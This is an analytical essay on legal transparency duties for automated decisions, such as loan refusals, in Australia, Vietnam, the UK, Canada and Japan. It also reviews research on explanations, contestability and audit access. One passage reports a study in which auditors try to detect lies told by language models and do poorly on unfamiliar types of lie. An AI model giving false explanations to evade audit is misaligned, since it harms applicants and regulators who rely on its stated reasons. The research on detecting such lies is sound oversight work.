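The duty also covers software that isn't AI. In one of the regulator's examples, it covers a spreadsheet formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and staff rely on the score to decide whom to call back first. It doesn't cover a formula that only calculates a caller's age from a date of birth.

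The duty also applies when a person makes the final decision, if the program's output was a key factor. A bank therefore can't avoid it by having loan officers approve the model's refusals, though doing so might avoid Brazil's rules on solely automated decisions. OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) explain that the duty covers every relevant decision from 10 December onward, regardless of when the bank installed the model.

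The policy must state the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds in which they substantially assist a person. For the bank, this passage would probably be enough:

"We use computer programs to assess loan applications. They use your income, debts, employment details and repayment history. They refuse some applications without human involvement. For others, they produce a risk score that our staff rely on."

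Firms can meet this duty, since an inspector can check every sentence of the passage against the bank's systems. But a refused applicant can't tell from it whether a program or an officer decided their case, or why. The OAIC acknowledges that the duty doesn't give people a right to contest a decision or request information, and doesn't require firms to notify the person affected. The duty also excludes commercially confidential information.

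The passage could be even vaguer. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, which draws on the regulator's final guidance from September, gives "financial information" as an example of a kind of personal information. A bank that looks only at declared income and one that analyses two years of card purchases could both use that phrase. I think the regulator should insist on more detail, because an applicant who learned that a bank studied their purchases might well choose another bank.

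The hardest part for many organisations will be finding all the programs. If an employer lets managers use a chatbot to draft performance assessments that determine promotions, the OAIC would treat the employer as having arranged for the program. The employer's legal department may not know that any manager does this.

In October 2025 the regulator reviewed the information that 23 government agencies with legal authority to automate decisions must publish under freedom of information law. Only 17% of the agencies disclosed that they used automation in decisions. For another 74%, the reviewers couldn't tell whether they used it. Some of these agencies may not have used their authority, but the public had no way of knowing. None of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions, according to Mondaq's *Automated decision-making and public reporting lessons for government agencies*.

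The new duty carries penalties. The regulator can issue infringement and compliance notices to organisations whose privacy policies omit the required information (Johnson Winter Slattery, 2025). The OAIC first used these powers on 3 December, a week before the duty begins (OAIC, 2026).

Western Australia has gone further for the bodies covered by its own privacy law. Since July 2026 they have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use automation, and let people ask for human intervention. The Law Council of Australia's *ADM Transparency Obligation* calls for individual notice of automated administrative decisions across the country, and for reasons that a human can explain. Individual notice would cost a bank almost nothing, because it already sends each applicant a letter and knows how it made the decision. Applicants would learn far more from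 one added sentence in that letter than from the privacy policy, which few of them will read.

### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and combines labels, notices and a government database. Article 11 sets out the general duties (government translation, VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on generated audio, images and video. Deployers must notify the public when content, including text, could cause confusion about real events or people.

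A decree specifies how to apply the labels. Providers can use metadata or digital signatures, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. According to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content*, deployers can label the content itself, in a caption or an audio announcement, and a film can carry the label in its end credits. End credits won't help someone who sees only a 20-second clip from the film. If one company generates a video and another publishes it, the first must pass on the information needed for the label, which addresses a common way that labels get lost.

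Article 14 adds duties for high-risk systems. Providers and deployers must give users and affected people public information "at functional description level", together with operating methods and risk warnings. The law expressly protects source code, detailed algorithms and parameters. If Vietnam treats credit scoring as high-risk, a bank might comply by publishing this:

"This system estimates how likely an applicant is to miss repayments, based on income, debts and credit history. Our staff use the estimate to approve or refuse loans. It may be less accurate for people with short credit histories."

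The warning is more useful than anything in the Australian passage, because a young applicant could use it to argue for a review. But the description would be the same for every applicant. Article 14 also requires accountability to suit the system's technical capabilities, which resembles South Korea's feasibility clause. Here, though, the law requires so little that a company would rarely need to invoke that limit.

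As with India's draft guidance, a scoring model behind an ordinary web form might not trigger the notice in Article 11.

Providers in Vietnam classify their own AI systems as high, medium or low risk, and must report high- and medium-risk systems to the science ministry through an online portal before launch. Under the law, the portal is also meant to give the public information about AI systems. China's algorithm registry covers only online services that could sway public opinion, but Vietnam's portal is not limited to these and could include a bank's model. How much the public learns will depend on which fields the government decides to publish.

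### Registers of government systems in the UK and Canada

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithms on a government website. The government introduced it in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact directly with the public. Each record starts with a short summary, followed by the tool's owner and supplier, its purpose, the data behind it, how staff use its output, and the risks the department has identified.

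For someone refused a benefit, the most useful field is probably the one describing how staff use the output. It may show that a score determined which claims an official examined closely, and a lawyer could then ask for the score.

However, departments were slow to publish. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no department had registered an AI system since the standard became mandatory. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. More have appeared since, but without a separate list of the tools that need a record, nobody outside government can calculate what share of them have one.

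A count of records also doesn't show how complete they are. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal assessment of a model that the UK's welfare department used to look for fraud in claims for benefit advances. The assessment had found statistically significant disparities between groups of claimants, and it became public through a legal charity's freedom of information request, not through the register. A record that described the model's purpose and data accurately but left out such a result would mislead readers about how well the model worked.

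Canada requires federal agencies to score their own systems. Before an agency automates an administrative decision, it must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, the data and the people affected. The score places the system at one of four levels, and at the two higher levels a human must make the final decision.

The agency also earns points for precautions. If it gets at least 80% of the available points, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%. A system at 55% of the maximum risk score is at level III, but the reduction brings it below 50%, into level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. One scored question is whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions when required. An agency could truthfully answer yes for almost any model, because the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone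 has tested the reasons.

The published assessments are still useful to specialists because they include the agency's answers. A researcher can see, for example, that an agency described its own algorithm as difficult to explain. Canada's directive separately requires agencies to give people a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made, and an answer like that would be good grounds for questioning the agency's explanation.

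For a long time, few assessments were available. In April 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed 303 automated tools that Canadian federal bodies had used or tested, while the official site had 18 impact assessments. Many of the 303 didn't make administrative decisions, so they didn't need an assessment. In November 2025 the government launched a broader AI register with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. The register gives journalists and researchers a much better starting point, though a short entry naming a system and its purpose can't replace a full assessment.

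### Japan's reliance on guidance

Japan has chosen not to make most of these duties compulsory. Its AI law, passed in May 2025, asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then advise the company. Voluntary guidelines for businesses set out detailed expectations, including disclosure to users and other affected people.

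The government's stated reason is that Japan lags behind other countries in developing and using AI, and it wants to encourage innovation while dealing with the risks. In early 2025, its expert council recommended new legal rules only for problems that companies couldn't be expected to solve voluntarily, with existing laws handling many of the rest.

This reasoning is stronger for explanations than for notices. There is a case for waiting until explanation methods improve, but banks can already write accurate notices at little cost. Under voluntary guidance, the banks with the least to hide are the most likely to publish a notice, and an applicant who doesn't find one can't tell whether the bank has no such system or has decided not to mention it.

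## Whether recipients can use and check an explanation

A bank's explanation can be true and still not help the people who receive it. The applicant may be unable to act on it, the employee who oversees the model may trust it too much, and the inspector may have no way to check it. Experiments on how applicants and employees use explanations have had mixed results. Most of them used volunteers making hypothetical decisions.

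### Applying again after a refusal

A counterfactual tells applicants what to change. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested in three experiments whether this helps them when they reapply. Participants played career counsellors to students who had failed to get an internship. They read each student's refusal letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible.

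The software that wrote the letters had no information about the course timetable. Similarly, a bank's model has no information about the childcare duties that prevent an applicant from working longer hours.

Some letters contained a counterfactual, and others contained reason codes, a list of the factors that had counted most. Students were about equally likely to be accepted with either kind of letter. But when the timetable clashed with the counterfactual's advice, students whose counsellors had followed the advice were accepted later. Counsellors with reason codes more often considered speed as well as success.

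Adding the size of each factor to the reason codes brought no significant improvement. Two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes did, but those acceptances still came later when the timetable clashed. Participants liked reason codes least in every experiment, so a bank that chose its letter format by customer survey might well drop reason codes even though they work.

Counsellors in an experiment have less at stake than a refused borrower, and courses are easier to change than debts. Still, the results fit earlier research. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises studies in which people generally found counterfactuals more actionable than lists of factors, but a counterfactual that didn't suit the person could be worse than a list. A bank can avoid most of this problem by including both a counterfactual and a list of factors in the letter, which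 takes two sentences for the applicant with debt and arrears.

### Contesting a refusal

Advice on reapplying assumes that the refusal was correct. An applicant who thinks the bank made a mistake needs evidence, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals and LIME have limited value for this purpose. It adds that decision makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that people could use against them.

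In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gives the example of a person who learns that their risk score was 0.73 but can't verify the score or find out what would have changed it. Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries and recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained about the system.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
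| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers with some access won 93% of their completed cases, while those without any won 9%. All six challenges that failed despite full access were against online platforms, which a US law protects from liability.

As Stewart acknowledges, these figures don't prove that evidence helps challengers win. People with strong cases are more likely to find lawyers who can obtain evidence. Stewart's coding of borderline cases also contributes to the result. Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their complaint stayed general. General complaints would probably fail more often anyway. If all 17 open cases without access succeeded, the success rate for that group would be 64%.

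Stewart proposes letting people submit altered versions of their own application to see whether the decision changes. The applicant with debt and arrears could remove the arrears, see that the application is approved, and then focus on proving that the arrears belonged to someone else. Banks would worry about revealing their models, but ten tries with yes-or-no answers would disclose very little about a model with 30 inputs.

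Many people would need help to use such a right. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding contestability on the margins*, found significant barriers to contesting decisions about public services in rural South India and the urban north-east of the United States, and described how NGO workers and lawyers help people through the process. According to Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, the research covered refusals of housing assistance made without algorithms, to learn how people already deal with them. People who already need help to contest an ordinary refusal are unlikely to find it easier when an algorithm is involved. A right to test a decision would therefore be more useful if an NGO worker could exercise it on the applicant's behalf.

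### Trust and perceived fairness

Explanations seem to improve people's opinion of a decision more than their ability to challenge it. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, repeated an earlier experiment on automated government decisions in China. As in the original, explainability increased trust. Transparency had more effect when decisions involved a lot of discretion. Unlike in the original, accessibility also affected trust.

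*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes another study in which clear, individual reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. The reasons also significantly narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between the two.

This is a benefit if the reasons are true, but a plausible false reason would probably have much the same effect. A government that judged its transparency rules by public trust could therefore be satisfied with letters that give the wrong reasons.

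### Employees who oversee the model

Brazil's bill, South Korea's AI Basic Act and India's draft guidance all rely to some extent on people who can correct the model. An explanation is supposed to help them notice when the model is wrong.

Experiments give only weak support for the idea that recipients can use and check an explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model didn't meaningfully improve people's accuracy. People relied on the AI more, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions. The paper cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that adding explanations based on features or rules to an AI's prediction often does not improve decisions. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people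 given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations slightly increased appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The increase was 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no measurable fall in how often people overrode wrong advice. According to the paper, these results should not be taken to show that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

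Overall results can improve without that ability. Suppose a bank's model gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 applications. An officer follows 70% of the right recommendations and overrides half of the wrong ones, making 56 + 10 = 66 correct decisions. Explanations then make the officer ten percentage points more likely to agree with any recommendation, which raises the total to 64 + 8 = 72. But the purpose of human oversight is to catch mistakes, and the officer now catches only 8 of the model's 20 instead of 10.

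*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment with a European public employment agency's counsellors between October 2019 and June 2020. The counsellors had to look at a model's risk assessment for each newly registered jobseeker, and those in the treatment group also saw SHAP values. The paper concludes that explanations can give people unwarranted extra confidence in options that match their existing beliefs. For example, a counsellor who already thinks older people struggle to find work might trust a score more after seeing that age contributed most to it, whether or not the score is right.

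Explanations aimed at a specific problem may work better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 online participants made parole decisions unaided, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus information about bias. The paper reports that the added information made decisions fairer, but the researchers simulated this information with a random number generator. The experiment is therefore evidence that people respond to warnings about bias, but not that a bank can produce accurate ones. A bank's officers might also respond if its software wrongly reported low bias.

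Officers may get more from the documents behind a recommendation than from the AI's explanation of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while the others tended to use the evidence. The sources people call useful don't always improve their decisions, but an officer who has the applicant's payslips can at least discover that the model misread one.

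A supervisor can find out how well a bank's officers catch wrong recommendations through a test. The bank could add 50 old applications, each with a deliberately wrong recommendation, to the officers' normal work and count how many they catch with and without explanations.

### The bank chooses its own explanation

A bank generally wants its own officers to catch errors, because errors cost it money. It has less reason to help an applicant or inspector who may use an explanation against it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where engineers debug a model, for example, from adversarial ones, where a customer might contest a refusal. In an adversarial setting, the party that owes the explanation also chooses how to produce it.

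The bank can therefore try several methods, settings and reference populations, and keep the explanation it prefers. Its choice of model matters too.

Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. On a medical dataset, they trained one classifier to 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so an inspector who received only the explanations might not notice that a model had learned nothing useful.

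A bank can choose the explanation that suits it without saying anything false, because many different explanations are defensible. Researchers have also shown that companies can deliberately make explanation tools give misleading results.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an inspector who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly. This is good advice for detecting discrimination, but a discrimination test won't show whether the reasons in the bank's letters were true. If the law entitles applicants to reasons, somebody also has to check those reasons, and the inspector can use the same access to do it.

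They also argued that a government unwilling to give companies this discretion would have to ban black-box models and require readable ones. They expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this in an adversarial setting.

### Documents, queries and internals

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort an auditor's access into several types. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, data and internal test results. Black-box access lets the auditor query the system and see its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations, and grey-box access provides some of this internal information. For a refusal letter, the main differences are roughly these:

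| Access | What an inspector can check | What the inspector may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and data | Whether the bank held the figures it cites and followed its own procedure | Whether those figures affected the decision |
| Queries | Whether changing a stated reason changes the result | Rare failures, and answers that the bank has altered |
| Internals | Whether the model inferred something that isn't in the file, such as nationality | Whatever present interpretability tools can't detect |

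Customers without special access could try to check a bank by pooling their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that this can take a very large number of letters. LIME and similar methods describe the model only for people similar to the applicant, so checking an explanation requires decisions on several such people.

If "similar" means falling within the same tenth of the population on each of five unrelated inputs, only one person in 100,000 would be similar to a given applicant. A consumer group with 10,000 letters would expect 0.1 letters from such people, and it would need a million letters to expect ten. Each additional unrelated input multiplies the number needed by ten, so collecting enough letters soon becomes impossible. The proof doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't define a neighbourhood in this way. It also assumes that the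 letters come from a random sample of people. An inspector who can submit invented applications avoids much of the problem by making near copies of one applicant.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) seems right to treat query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers come from the system itself and queries carry less risk for the company than deeper access does. Casper and colleagues object that queries can prove a failure exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. They also think explanations based only on queries are unreliable. That matters less if the inspector just wants to know whether one change reverses a decision.

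Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what each type of access adds. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how many queries each could make, how large it was and how much of the audited model it could see.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Among reasonably large auditors, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs.

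Another task was to detect a company that secretly swaps the auditor's application for a different one and returns the model's answer to that. Auditors who saw only decisions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score and its internal layers raised their average AUC from 0.50 to about 0.7. These were artificial models with five inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to a bank. More simply, an inspector can also resubmit 200 applications the bank has already decided and check that the results match the letters customers received.

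The auditors also tried to detect lies by four large language models. They reached an average AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to the models' internals, and 0.92 with only 100 conversations and access to the internal layer closest to the output. Auditors with the most data and full access averaged 0.99, but only 0.67 when Goyal and colleagues tested them on types of lie they hadn't trained on. So even with full access to a bank's language model, a regulator couldn't certify that the model's explanations were honest.

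Companies can give inspectors access to a model's internals without giving them a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest remote interfaces that run an auditor's tests on the company's servers, or secure rooms at its offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists activations and, where available, chain-of-thought traces under access to internals. A financial supervisor that wants the original reasoning behind a language model's refusal should therefore ask for it explicitly, because "access to outputs" may not include it.

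### What five regulators can demand

Regulators in Brazil, South Korea, China, India and Singapore can obtain documents. Whether they can query a model is less clear, and none of the main laws appears to mention weights or activations.

| Regulator | Documents and records | Queries | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's ANPD | Can audit how a company processes personal data | Not spelled out, but a proper audit for discrimination would probably need them | When a company withholds information as a trade secret, or as part of general supervision |
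| South Korea's science ministry | Can demand material and inspect it at the company's premises | Not spelled out | When it learns of a suspected breach, including through a complaint |
| China's CAC | Receives filings and can demand explanations during inspections | Gets test accounts for public chatbots | Before and after launch |
| India's RBI | Can inspect a bank's books | Not spelled out, though the June draft calls for audit rights over suppliers | At any time |
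| Singapore's MAS | Can inspect a bank's books | Not spelled out | Routinely |

The CAC has the most established practice of querying models, but mainly to check content. It could use the same accounts to test whether a chatbot's stated reasons are accurate, although the filing rules give it no particular incentive to do so.

The two central banks probably have more power over lenders than the wording suggests, because a bank is unlikely to refuse its supervisor's request to run 100 test applications. The ANPD and South Korea's science ministry don't have such a continuing relationship with the companies they regulate, so they would benefit more from an explicit right to query. South Korean banks also answer to financial supervisors, who can inspect them without waiting for a complaint under the AI Basic Act.

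Waiting for complaints works especially poorly for misleading explanations, because an applicant who receives a convincing false reason is unlikely to complain. The ministry could reduce this risk by testing a random sample of letters each year. Brazil has a similar problem because Article 20's audit power applies when a company withholds information. A company that gives a plausible but wrong explanation hasn't withheld anything, so the ANPD would have to rely on its general power to audit.

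If a bank rents its model from a foreign developer, its regulator may struggle to obtain the weights even with a clear legal right to them. Queries are much easier to arrange because the bank can already send applications to the model. The regulator could check many of the reasons in refusal letters if it had a legal right to submit test applications through the bank, and if the bank had to keep the version that made each decision available for a fixed period. The bank would need a contract with the developer to guarantee that the version stays available for that long.
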